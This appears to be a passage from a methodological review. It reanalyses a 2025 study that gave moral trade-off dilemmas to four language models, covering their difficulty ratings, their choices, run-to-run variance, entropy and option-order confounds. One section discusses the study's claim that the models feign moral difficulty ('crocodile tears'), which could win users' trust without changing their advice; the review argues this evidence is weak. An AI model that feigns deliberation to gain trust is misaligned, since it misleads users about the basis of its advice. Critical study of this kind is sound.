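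Researchers have measured these patients' choices, speed and sweating, so the claim that the patients feel less conflict is an inference. They may decide quickly because they feel no pull towards the other option, but the review suggests that they cannot foresee the future effects of their actions, which could also explain their speed. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* relies on a similar inference for healthy people, treating their longer reaction times as a sign that a dilemma is difficult. Some researchers also call certain dilemmas "high-conflict", as *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* does when describing a study of six patients with ventromedial damage. The term classifies the dilemma and does not measure how torn a particular patient felt.

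Carmona-Perera and colleagues measured difficulty directly, though in healthy adults. They also showed participants 40 pictures, some showing violence, injury or poverty. People who felt less in control of their emotions when looking at the unpleasant pictures rated the moral dilemmas as harder, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.29. But people who saw more moral content in the pictures did not rate the dilemmas as harder.

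Of the results in these studies, that second one comes closest to comparing noticing moral content with finding moral choices difficult, and it counts against a simple link between them. But it is weak evidence against the contrasts. Carmona-Perera and colleagues chose the moral pictures because people in a pilot study saw strong moral content in them, which left little room for participants to differ. They also used each person's average difficulty across the moral dilemmas, and Dora and Emil could have the same average.

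## Running the protocol on language models

In April 2025, Hubbard and colleagues gave Hanselmann and Tanner's dilemmas to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, and DeepSeek's V3. They published the results as a working paper in December 2025 and in the journal *AI and Ethics* in April 2026. The models rated taboo choices easiest, as the students in Zurich had. But they rated a choice between two jobs about as hard as a choice between two sacred values, and they nearly always favored the same option in tragic trade-offs.

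### Sensitivity as one of four abilities

Hubbard and colleagues treat sensitivity as one part of "ethical-moral intelligence". Stupu developed this concept for people in his doctoral research with the Delphi method, which draws together the views of a panel of experts. In people it includes qualities such as kindness and forgiveness. As Hubbard explains in the Ash Center's *Q & A*, published by the Harvard research centre where she works, the team removed everything that depends on feeling, because they hold that AI models have none. That left four components:

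- Expertise is knowing about moral issues and arguing credibly for a solution, as a moral philosopher might.
- Sensitivity is recognizing that a situation raises a moral issue.
- Coherence is consistency between stated beliefs and actual choices.
- Transparency is openness about the values and reasoning behind an answer.

They call the framework a pilot and don't claim that the list is complete. They designed their experiment to test only sensitivity and describe it as a baseline test. The null hypothesis is that models show no sensitivity to sacred values. Rejecting it would not show that a model has full moral sensitivity, or that it would notice a moral issue buried in an ordinary request.

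### How they ran the test

Each model went through the protocol 15 times, for 60 runs in total. Every run started in a fresh conversation, and all the models received the same prompts. Hubbard and colleagues added no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before the user's first message). They randomly assigned each run to one of the two scenario combinations from 2008.

The scenarios and questionnaires came from Hanselmann and Tanner's second experiment, so that is the experiment to compare the models with. The designs differed in that each run covered all three types of trade-off, whereas each student had seen only two. Hubbard and colleagues also report no questionnaire about negative emotions, so the study measured how difficult the models rated a choice but not how distressing.

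They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses in advance. Their main hypothesis was that tragic trade-offs would be harder than both taboo and routine ones. They also predicted that scores on the Sacred Values Measure would differ between the two options in taboo trade-offs, but not in tragic or routine ones.

The working paper contains no results for this second prediction. Hubbard and colleagues argue that one taboo option must have seemed more sacred to the models because they chose it every time. This is weaker evidence than the scores would provide, since a model could also choose an option only for its usefulness. The scores would be even more useful for the tragic scenarios, because if a model rated safety at 6 and environmental protection at 3, it was in effect facing a taboo trade-off.

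### The difficulty ratings

The table gives the average difficulty rating on the seven-point scale, the two contrasts, and the number of runs in which taboo dilemmas were rated easiest, routine ones in the middle and tragic ones hardest.

| | Tragic | Taboo | Routine | Tragic minus taboo | Tragic minus routine | Runs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.06 | 5.61 | 2.54 | −1.01 | 1 of 15 (6.67%) |
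| DeepSeek | 5.20 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 2.27 | −0.22 | 5 of 15 (33.33%) |
| GPT | 5.37 | 2.62 | 4.88 | 2.75 | 0.49 | 13 of 15 (86.67%) |
| Llama | 3.60 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 2.00 | −0.20 | 5 of 15 (33.33%) |
| All four models | 4.69 | 2.30 | 4.93 | 2.39 | −0.24 | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Students, second experiment | 4.64 | 3.11 | 3.77 | 1.53 | 0.87 | unknown |

All four models rated tragic choices at least two points harder than taboo ones, a wider gap than the students showed. The gap is far too large to be due to chance and confirms half of the main hypothesis.

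The other half failed because the models rated tragic choices slightly easier than routine ones, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.077). Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models found the two equally difficult. A non-significant result can't establish that by itself, but their test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.03 for the overall contrast, well below the students' 0.87.

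The models rated tragic choices almost exactly as hard as the students did. Their difficulty ranking differs from the students' because they rated the job offer, the only routine scenario, much harder, at 4.93 compared with the students' 3.77. The students read the unabridged German text, so they may have had more details to consider.

The results also differed between models. The negative contrast in the overall average comes entirely from Claude, since the other three models average almost exactly zero. Hubbard and colleagues report that only Claude showed a significant difference between tragic and routine choices, but from their figures GPT appears to have shown one too, in the opposite direction. GPT's gap was 0.49 points over 15 runs, with standard deviations of only 0.24 for tragic choices and 0.25 for routine ones, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The difference went the same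 way in 13 of the 15 runs. The follow-up test may have used one estimate of random error for all four models. Llama's ratings varied much more from run to run, so a shared estimate could easily have hidden a small but consistent difference in GPT's.

Hubbard and colleagues classified each run by the order of its ratings. They found the human order in 24 of the 60 runs (40 per cent). Another 32 runs showed what they call the AI pattern, in which the taboo choice was easiest and the routine choice was at least as hard as the tragic one. Four runs fitted neither pattern. Random answers would produce the human order about one time in six, so 40 per cent is well above chance.

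It is harder to say whether 40 per cent is low by human standards. The "human order" is the order of the students' averages, and nobody knows how many individual students would have shown it, because none rated all three types in the second experiment. Judging from the averages and standard deviations, roughly a third of people would put the choices in that order if each person's three ratings were unrelated. The true share is probably higher, since someone who finds one choice hard tends to find others hard. Even so, the models' 40 per cent may not be unusual. Claude's single run looks low, and GPT may have followed the human order more regularly than people do.

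The description of the analysis mistakenly lists three levels for the AI model factor, although there were four models. The analysis seems to have included all four, because the reported statistics have 52 error degrees of freedom, which is 60 runs minus eight groups (four models, each with two scenario combinations).

### The choices

The models gave their choices on the same seven-point scale as the students, with answers below 4 favouring option 1. Option 1 was flood protection or safety at work in the taboo and tragic scenarios, and the better salary in the job scenario.

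| Trade-off | Option 1 | Midpoint | Option 2 | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.48 |
| Tragic | 52 | 6 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Routine | 26 | 31 | 3 | 3.45 |

The 52 tragic runs, or 87 per cent, are the study's most publicized result. *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, the Ash Center's media release about the journal article, calls the models' choices "sweeping" and "decisive". The choices were one-sided, but most were not emphatic. An average of 2.65 means that the typical answer was 2 or 3, whereas 1 would have clearly favoured option 1. Claude's average of 2.40 and standard deviation of 0.50 are possible only if it answered 2 in nine runs and 3 in the other six.

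Hubbard and colleagues note that the models chose the midpoint in a majority of runs on the routine choices, but this was not true of every model. By the same arithmetic, Claude must have chosen it 13 times, DeepSeek 12 times, Llama 6 times and GPT never. GPT always leaned towards the better salary.

They also write that people choose more or less at random in routine and tragic trade-offs, and that the models resembled people in the routine ones, but the 2008 figures don't support this. The students clearly leaned towards the better salary, averaging 2.74. GPT averaged 2.73, while Claude and DeepSeek averaged 4.00 and 3.93. GPT also reproduced the human order of difficulty most often.

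Claude and DeepSeek, which usually chose the midpoint, rated the job offer as more difficult than the other models did. These two results may be linked, because the difficulty scale partly measures indecision. A model with no preference between the jobs will get a fairly high score if its answers are consistent. Some of the apparent differences in how models respond to moral values may therefore be differences in how they respond to two vaguely described jobs.

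### The charge of crocodile tears

Hubbard and colleagues found that the models rated tragic choices as hard, but nearly always favoured the option that dealt with an immediate threat to human safety, at the expense of the environment or of young people's training. They conclude that the professed difficulty hides a fixed order of priorities. They say this combination would be a sign of duplicity in a person, and the title of their paper comes from the idea that the models only appear to agonize.

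Kidd goes further in *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, calling the models' ambivalence "purely superficial" and comparing them to a politician who pretends to struggle before doing the predictable thing. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu are more cautious in the journal abstract, where they describe the discrepancy as "potentially undermining trustworthiness", than in the earlier working paper, which omitted "potentially".

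The criticism is mainly about coherence, although the experiment was designed to test sensitivity. It succeeds only if uniform choices are inconsistent with real difficulty, which is disputable.

Hubbard and colleagues consider two explanations for the pattern. One is that the models did not recognize the tragic choices as tragic, in which case all four models may follow the same narrow moral code. The other starts from Chang's idea that two options can be on a par. People facing such a choice may settle it by asking what sort of person they want to be, and Hubbard and colleagues think an AI model has no sense of identity that would let it do the same. The experiment did not test either explanation. The unreported scores on the Sacred Values Measure would be direct evidence about the first.

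Their practical worry is that if people trust advisers who seem to struggle with hard questions, a model could gain users' trust by reporting a difficulty that makes no difference to its advice. They cite research in which Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of a well-known New York Times column. The worry is plausible, but the experiment does not show this happening, because the models filled in questionnaires and no users read their answers. An ordinary user would see a few paragraphs of advice, which might express more hesitation than a rating of 5 does, or no hesitation at all.

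Hubbard and colleagues recommend that developers disclose what moral reasoning a model uses, and that the model explain the trade-offs and how much weight it gives to each value. The model could also ask users about their own values before answering. As a "simple fix", they suggest that models alert users to moral ambiguity and decline to recommend an action.

If a model disclosed that it put immediate safety ahead of the environment, a user could disagree with that priority. Declining to recommend anything would reduce the model's influence on the user's decision, but its priorities would stay hidden and might still affect which facts it mentioned. In the Ash Center's interview, Hubbard says that models should at least recognize moral questions on which they can't truly advise, and that if they do answer, they should explain their reasoning and the weight they gave each consideration.

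Hubbard and colleagues' last recommendation is to evaluate models with badges that certify separate abilities, which institutions could require for particular uses. They object that policymakers are building benchmarks into regulation, including the EU's AI Act, despite the benchmarks' known flaws. Their own results show that badges would also need careful design. If a badge for moral sensitivity required a model's difficulty ratings to follow the same order as humans' ratings, GPT would probably earn it and Claude would not, because of how they rated a job offer with no moral content.

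### Model versions and settings

Anyone repeating the test has to make several decisions that Hubbard and colleagues leave out or describe only briefly. The first is exactly which model to use. Companies often change a model without changing its name. Hubbard and colleagues mention a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering and that OpenAI soon withdrew. That update came out in April 2025, the month of the tests, so a name and a month are not enough to identify the model. Researchers should record the dated version if the company provides one.

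Researchers should also record whether they used the model through a chat application or an API. A company's chat application usually adds a system prompt, whereas the API usually does not, so "no additional system prompts" could describe either. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can answer immediately or write out their reasoning first, and the two modes may produce different ratings.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely pieces. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so 15 runs may provide little more information than one. At higher temperatures, less likely answers appear more often. Hubbard and colleagues do not report the temperature, so we can't tell whether GPT's ratings varied less than Llama's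 because of the models or because of the settings. A repeat should use the same temperature for every model where possible, and ideally test more than one temperature.

### How many runs, and of what

*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) warns that a model given the same dilemma twice can reach different judgements for different reasons, so each model needs more than one run. Fifteen runs per model are enough to reveal large differences between models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of runs in the human order is about 60 to 98 per cent for GPT and almost zero to 32 per cent for Claude. For DeepSeek and Llama it is 12 to 62 per cent, so either might show the human order in most runs or in very few.

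Hubbard and colleagues say that they treated the models as they would human participants. Fifteen runs of one model are more like questioning one person 15 times, erasing her memory each time, than like questioning 15 people. The model's answers vary because of random sampling rather than the individual differences that cause the students' answers to vary. A very small p-value therefore indicates that the same model would answer the same prompts in the same way again, but it provides little evidence about other models or dilemmas.

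More runs can't make up for a narrow set of scenarios. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details about consequences, emotions and relationships to moral dilemmas and tested 22 language models on the results. Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the moral rule. People shifted too, but the details that affected them most were not the ones that affected the models most. A gap between models and people in one version of a dilemma might therefore shrink or grow in another. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) also describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent. A researcher who can run each model 60 times would learn more from running four wordings 15 times each than from running one wording 60 times.

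Hubbard and colleagues split each model's 15 runs between two scenario combinations, which leaves only seven or eight runs per combination if the split was even. They do not give separate results for flood protection and safety. The Zurich averages hid large differences between scenarios, so anyone repeating the runs should publish results for each scenario.

### The order of options and questions

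Hanselmann and Tanner randomized the order of the two options, but Hubbard and colleagues do not say whether they did the same. The scenario they print lists safety at work first and environmental protection second.

If the options always appeared in the same order, we can't separate a preference for safety from a preference for whichever option came first. Across all three types of trade-off, the models favoured option 1 in 138 of 180 answers, chose the midpoint in 37 and favoured option 2 in only 5. Even in the job scenario, which has nothing to do with human safety, they favoured option 1 over option 2 by 26 answers to 3. The models may just have preferred safety and higher pay. The order may also have varied, and the researchers may have added the label "option 1" afterwards, as Hanselmann and Tanner did in their tables. A repeat of the study can settle this by presenting each pair in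 both orders equally often and reporting the two sets of answers separately.

Each of the story's three steps should be sent as a separate message, after the model has answered the previous one. A model that receives the whole script at once can read about the conflict before it rates either option, which defeats the purpose of telling the story in steps.

If all three scenarios are in one conversation, the model's earlier answers remain in its context, so it might rate a tragic choice as harder because it has just rated a taboo choice as easy. Separate conversations avoid this, but the researcher then can't calculate a contrast for a single run. If the scenarios share a conversation, their order should be random.

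It is unclear whether the models rated difficulty before or after choosing. Hubbard and colleagues write that the models chose between the options and then completed the five-item difficulty scale, and that the measures were exactly those of 2008. But the students completed that scale before choosing. If the models did choose first, their ratings are not strictly comparable with the students'. Anyone repeating the test should take the order from the prompts in the full protocol, which Hubbard and colleagues posted on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research materials, and not from the paper's summary.

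A model's choice can influence the ratings that follow it. The model would contradict itself if it answered 4 and then reported being certain, or answered 2 and then reported having no idea which option to choose. Choosing first could therefore have raised the difficulty ratings for the job offer and lowered them for the tragic scenarios, which is how the models differed from the students. Rating difficulty first could instead influence the choice, since a model that has rated a dilemma very hard may answer closer to the midpoint to be consistent.

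With a language model, a researcher can copy the conversation just before the final questions, then ask for the choice in one copy and the difficulty rating in the other, so that neither answer affects the other. This isn't possible with people, so a researcher can only vary the order of the questions between groups.

### Newer models

Kidd described the tested models as "now outdated". No one seems to have published a rerun of the protocol on models released in 2026, so the results describe four systems as they were in April 2025. Later models may rate the scenarios differently, but Claude and GPT differed so much in the same month that guessing the direction would be risky.

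The closest newer evidence comes from a different kind of test, *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). *CLASH* contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas and 3,795 perspectives on them, each describing a character with particular values. It tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both newer than the versions Hubbard and colleagues used. When the right answer was that the decision was ambivalent, GPT-5 was correct only 24 per cent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51 per cent.

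These scores suggest that some later models still had trouble recognizing when a decision should leave someone torn. But in Lee and colleagues' study, the models judged decisions in light of values the researchers supplied, and their judgments could be compared with a correct answer. In Hanselmann and Tanner's protocol, respondents report how hard a choice is for them, and no rating is correct. A model could therefore do badly on Lee and colleagues' test and still rank choices by difficulty in the same order as people do on Hanselmann and Tanner's.

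## Telling an undecided model from a consistent one

Kidd calls the models' ambivalence "purely superficial" because they rated tragic trade-offs as hard but favoured the same option in 52 of 60 runs. Kidd infers from this consistency that the difficulty wasn't real, but a respondent with a modest preference could also find the choice hard and lean the same way every time.

### The case for the inference

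Hubbard and colleagues argue that real ethical tension should produce more varied choices than the models made. In both tragic scenarios of Hanselmann and Tanner's second experiment, the Zurich students' answers averaged close to the midpoint but varied widely. The models could also express indecision by choosing the midpoint. They did so in 31 of 60 runs on the job offer but in only 6 of the tragic runs, although they rated the two kinds of choice about equally hard.

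The difficulty scale strengthens the case, because two of its five items ask about ambivalence and certainty. A respondent who reported no ambivalence and complete certainty could average at most 4.6, even with the highest ratings on the other three items. In tragic trade-offs DeepSeek averaged 5.20 and GPT 5.37, so the ratings from both must have included some doubt. If both still leaned the same way in almost every run, that doubt seems not to have affected which option they favored.

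### Two sources of spread

The comparison with the students is less straightforward than it looks, because the spread of a group's answers mixes disagreement with indecision.

Suppose three committees of four people choose between safety at work and pollution control on the seven-point scale, and everyone answers on four occasions. On the first committee, two members always answer 2 and two always answer 6. On the second, every member answers 2 twice and 6 twice. On the third, two members answer 2 three times and 6 once, while the other two do the reverse. We can split the variance (the square of the standard deviation) as follows:

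total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the personal averages.

| Committee | Within people | Between people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm members who disagree | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Members who all waver | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Some of each | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A researcher who asked each person only once could get two 2s and two 6s from any of these committees. The Zurich students likewise gave one answer per scenario, so nobody can say how much of their variance of 4.28 for safety against environmental protection was indecision.

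Repeated runs of one model are like repeated answers from one person. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even". It likewise attributes variation between runs to noise around a fixed judgment.

The published averages and standard deviations imply that about 96 per cent of the variance in the models' tragic choices lay within models and 4 per cent between them. Llama alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of the within-model variance. The models' overall standard deviation of 0.98 therefore mostly reflects inconsistency in each model's own choices, whereas the students' 2.07 combines inconsistency within individuals with disagreement between them.

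For a fairer comparison, we would need students who had answered the same scenario many times. The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much their answers might have varied. For the pair of patients that split participants 53 to 47, the stability figures imply that between about a quarter and a half of the variance came from individuals changing their own answers. If the same were true of the scenario weighing safety against environmental protection, one student asked repeatedly would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.4. Claude, DeepSeek and GPT, at 0.50 to 0.70, would still be steadier than the student, and Llama, at 1.68, would be less steady. This is only a guess, since choosing between patients differs from answering on a seven-point scale, but it suggests that the true gap is smaller than it appears in the published figures.

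The variance between models is based on only four of them. If people split evenly on a question, four chosen at random will all lean the same way one time in eight. The models seem to have agreed on both tragic scenarios, which is less likely to happen by chance than agreement on one.

### Hard choices and mild preferences

Anna, the manager who agonised for a week before backing safety, might agonise and back safety every time if someone could erase her memory and repeat that week 15 times. She would seem decisive from her choices alone and torn from her difficulty ratings alone, but that difference would not be evidence that she was pretending.

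The count of 52 out of 60 shows which way the models chose, and the distance from the midpoint shows how strongly. The table gives the average choice and the typical distance of a single answer from 4, calculated as for the students.

| | Tragic | Taboo | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, average choice | 2.65 | 1.48 | 3.45 |
| Four models, typical distance from 4 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 1.05 |
| GPT, average choice | 2.66 | 1.40 | 2.73 |
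| GPT, typical distance from 4 | 1.47 | 2.65 | 1.35 |
| Students in the second experiment, typical distance from 4 | 1.95 (flood), 2.07 (safety) | 2.44 (flood), 2.61 (safety) | 2.07 |

Hubbard and colleagues write that the models showed nearly as much consensus in tragic trade-offs as in taboo ones. This is true of direction, since 87 per cent of the models' choices leaned the same way in tragic trade-offs and 100 per cent did in taboo ones. But the models' average response was more than a point closer to the midpoint in tragic trade-offs, so their choices there were uniform without being especially decisive. A typical student leaned more strongly than a typical model run in these trade-offs, but the students leaned in different directions.

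A group of people can lean the way the models did and still find the choice very hard. In Hanselmann and Tanner's first experiment, students' average choice between safety at work and preserving jobs was 2.79, close to the models' 2.65. They rated its difficulty at 5.52, the highest figure for any scenario in either experiment. The standard deviation of their choices was 1.35, so more of the students than of the models probably went against their group's lean, but the average gives no reason to doubt that the students found the choice hard.

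GPT's answers make the inference even harder to defend. It leaned towards safety or flood protection about as much as towards a better salary, and it rated both kinds of choice as hard. If a steady leaning showed that GPT was feigning difficulty over safety, it would show the same about its difficulty in choosing between two jobs, where there is no moral concern to feign. All of GPT's difficulty ratings could be empty, but the tragic choices provide no special evidence for that broader claim about its self-reports.

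### Measuring the spread of choices with entropy

Entropy puts a number on how unpredictable a set of answers is. If p is the share of answers in each category, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum covers all the categories, and an empty category adds nothing. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. With three categories the maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which occurs when each category receives a third of the answers.

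For tragic trade-offs, the shares were 0.867 for option 1, 0.100 for the midpoint and 0.033 for option 2. They contribute 0.18, 0.33 and 0.16 bits to the entropy, for a total of 0.67. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally popular answers that would be just as unpredictable.

| Trade-off | Option 1, midpoint, option 2 | Entropy in bits | Effective number of categories |
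|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 60, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tragic | 52, 6, 2 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Routine | 26, 31, 3 | 1.23 | 2.3 |

By this measure, tragic choices were roughly midway between taboo and routine ones. They were clearly less uniform than the taboo choices but much more predictable than a coin flip.

Entropy does not measure the strength of a preference, because answers of 1 and 3 both count as option 1. It also treats the midpoint as another category. A model that always answered 4, the midpoint, would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that always answered 1, although the first never favors either option. Claude came close to this on the job offer, where it chose the midpoint in 13 of 15 runs, so its answers were very consistent but also undecided.

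The pooled figures also combine different models, just as the students' variance combined different people. Estimated from each model's average and standard deviation, the entropy of the job choices was 0.70 bits for Claude, 0.91 for DeepSeek, 1.27 for Llama and 0 for GPT, an average of 0.72 bits. The pooled entropy was 1.23 bits. The other 0.51 bits, about two-fifths of the apparent variety in these routine choices, came from different models favouring different answers.

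### Uniform answers outside tragic dilemmas

Language models repeat their answers to most questions, moral or otherwise, so uniform answers to a tragic choice are less surprising. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare questions to 19 model configurations ten times each. Models gave their most common answer in a median of 63 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the question. For the tragic choice, Claude gave its most common answer, 2, in nine of 15 runs (60 per cent), which is slightly below that range.

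In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, a model gave the same rating in every trial with "only", even at a temperature of 1.0, a setting many researchers expect to produce human-like variety. Temperature can vary the answers only if the model gives some probability to more than one.

A model can even be consistent because it ignores what a question means. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people and models rate 30 actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), then changed a few words. In one item, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the items, the changes shifted people's ratings by 2.20 points on average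 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. A model might similarly favour flood protection because of the word "flood", regardless of what the village would have to give up.

The little variation there is can still be informative. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit. They ran each model 15 times on each of 200 disputes and divided the entropy of its verdicts by the maximum possible. The result was 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3, two of the models in the 2025 experiment. These figures are low partly because the models ran at a temperature of 0.4.

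A model's verdict on a dispute was more likely to flip after a rewording if it had also varied between identical runs, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. The unstable verdicts were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Variation between runs is therefore some evidence of how close a case is for a model. A lack of variation is weaker evidence of a settled view, because retelling a dispute from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 7.5 per cent for trivial edits.

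Different models also tend to agree with each other. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), earlier research on open-ended questions found that answers were more alike across models than across one model's repeated outputs. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), ratings of emotions correlated at 0.72 on average between models, but at only 0.47 between models and people. Asking a model to play different people does not necessarily make its answers more varied. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 405B answer a survey question about abortion as members of many demographic groups. In 80 per cent of the groups, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers differed from the most common one. In real survey data from the United States, only 30 per cent of the groups were that uniform.

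So Claude, DeepSeek, GPT and Llama may agree more because their training is similar than because of anything particular to tragic choices. Their agreement could still matter to users, who would get the same advice from all four.

### Uncertainty in the output probabilities

Repeated runs indirectly estimate the probabilities from which the software draws a model's answer. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from some models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) did so for seven of its eight models, recording the probability of each number on a seven-point scale for 78 moral dilemmas. A single reading can distinguish a model that puts nearly all its probability on 3 from one that divides it between 2 and 6.

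It also removes a distortion caused by temperature. Suppose a model gives safety a probability of 0.7 and the environment 0.3. At a temperature of 1, it will choose safety in about 70 per cent of runs. At 0.4, the software raises both probabilities to the power of 2.5 (1/0.4) and rescales them to add up to 1, so the model chooses safety in about 89 per cent of runs. The temperature of the 2025 runs is unknown, so the 87 per cent could reflect a strong leaning or a fairly mild one.

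Studies that measure choice probabilities disagree about how decisive models are. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models gave a clear answer in each scenario, and that larger models were more decisive. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pairing of seven kinds of violation. They tested each model at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. Only 8 of the 60 sets followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. One pair below 90 per cent was enough to disqualify a set of 21 pairs, so most individual choices may still have been clear.

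Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way a set failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But *ABHBench* (2026) found no statistically significant order effects for most models, and effects in about 9 per cent of scenarios for two others. Statistical significance is a stricter criterion, because a small shift can change a ranking of seven items without being significant. Some researchers average the probabilities over both orders, as *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) does. This cancels a constant preference for the first option but also hides any reversals.

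Averaging can also make inconsistent choices look consistent. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices across severity levels and option orders, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same moral ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but the pooled rankings did not match those in the individual sets. The claim that the 2025 models followed one fixed moral code also relies on pooled answers to just two tragic scenarios.

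Probabilities don't establish what a model prefers. Wasson and colleagues note that treating the probability of the first piece of text as a preference is an assumption, and that models allowed to reason first can reach different conclusions. An even split between two options could also mean either indifference or conflict, as could a person's answer at the midpoint of a scale.

Researchers disagree about whether a consistent choice is a fault. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) scores a model's decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over versions of a dilemma, where p is the probability of one verdict. A model that splits evenly scores 0, one that gives the same verdict 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64, and one that never varies scores 1. The paper's reasoning is that nobody can justify a coin flip on moral grounds. *Who Gets the Kidney?* treats indecision as a possible sign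 of unresolved moral conflict and of a need for further thought. If Claude always gave the same verdict in a tragic dilemma, it would get full marks for decisiveness under the first approach but raise suspicion under the second.

### What a difficulty rating is evidence of

Even if uniform choices can't show that the reported difficulty was meaningless, more general evidence about models' self-reports might do so. Much of that evidence is discouraging. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too often, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. He also had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07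 to 0.18. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models report stable personality traits, but these reports do not consistently predict how the models behave. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly even though its test scenarios closely matched the questionnaire statements.

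People's self-reports don't predict their behaviour much better than models' do. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review by Dang, King and Inzlicht in which self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait correlated at about 0 to 0.20. A weak correlation between what a model reports and what it does therefore doesn't prove that the model is insincere, unless we would conclude the same about people.

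Difficulty ratings also differ from personality questionnaires because they concern one decision, and the model gives them in the same conversation as its choice. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) questions whether the gap between self-report and behaviour comes from the models or from earlier methods, which often used broad traits and separate sessions. For risk-taking, however, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that even specific questions in the same session predicted behaviour only weakly, and that the link disappeared when the sessions were separate.

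The 2025 data give an average difficulty rating and an average choice for each of four models on three types of trade-off. Across these 12 pairs of averages, difficulty has a correlation of −0.88 with the choice's distance from the midpoint, so the models reported more difficulty where they leaned less. Most of this correlation comes from the taboo choices, which were both easy and one-sided. Without them it is −0.50, and the eight remaining pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The ratings were related to the choices, but a model that simply kept its answers consistent within a conversation would also produce such a link, especially as the difficulty scale is worded in terms of certainty.

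Other studies show how a model's difficulty ratings could differ from what its choices suggest without any intention to mislead. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime, varying the severity of the crime and the closeness of the witness's relationship to the culprit. The models nearly always said that reporting the crime was right, but they often predicted that people would not report a friend or relative. When asked what it would do itself, a model gave answers that matched its view of what was right rather than its predictions about people. A difficulty rating might similarly draw on what a model has learned about human reactions, while the choice draws on what it has learned to recommend.

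A model can also state high confidence without committing to an answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small Llama model rated its confidence 8 out of 10 in several trolley cases where it had said only that there was no single right answer.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a concept in a model's internal activity. The pattern for a dilemma partly combined the patterns for the two conflicting values, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The study concludes that the models represent moral tension itself, not a judgment that has already resolved it. It does not show that this representation influences difficulty ratings, but it makes it harder to assume that the ratings have no internal basis.

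### Three readings of the 2025 results

The models may have reproduced the way people talk about hard choices. They rated tragic choices about as hard as the students did, but they rated the job offer much harder, so they were not simply copying the answers of people in this experiment. They may have learned from other writing, in which people often agonise over career decisions.

A mild, stable preference for immediate safety explains more of the data. It accounts for the consistent direction of the choices, the average of 2.65 and the intermediate difficulty, since the choice would be neither one-sided nor evenly balanced. It also fits the results for Claude, which rated the tragic choices easier than the job offer and leaned more strongly toward one option in them. GPT leaned about equally in both but rated the tragic choices half a point harder, which suggests that its difficulty ratings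 did not depend only on how evenly balanced the options were. A preference for whichever option came first would also explain the consistent direction, and it cannot be ruled out without knowing the order of the options.

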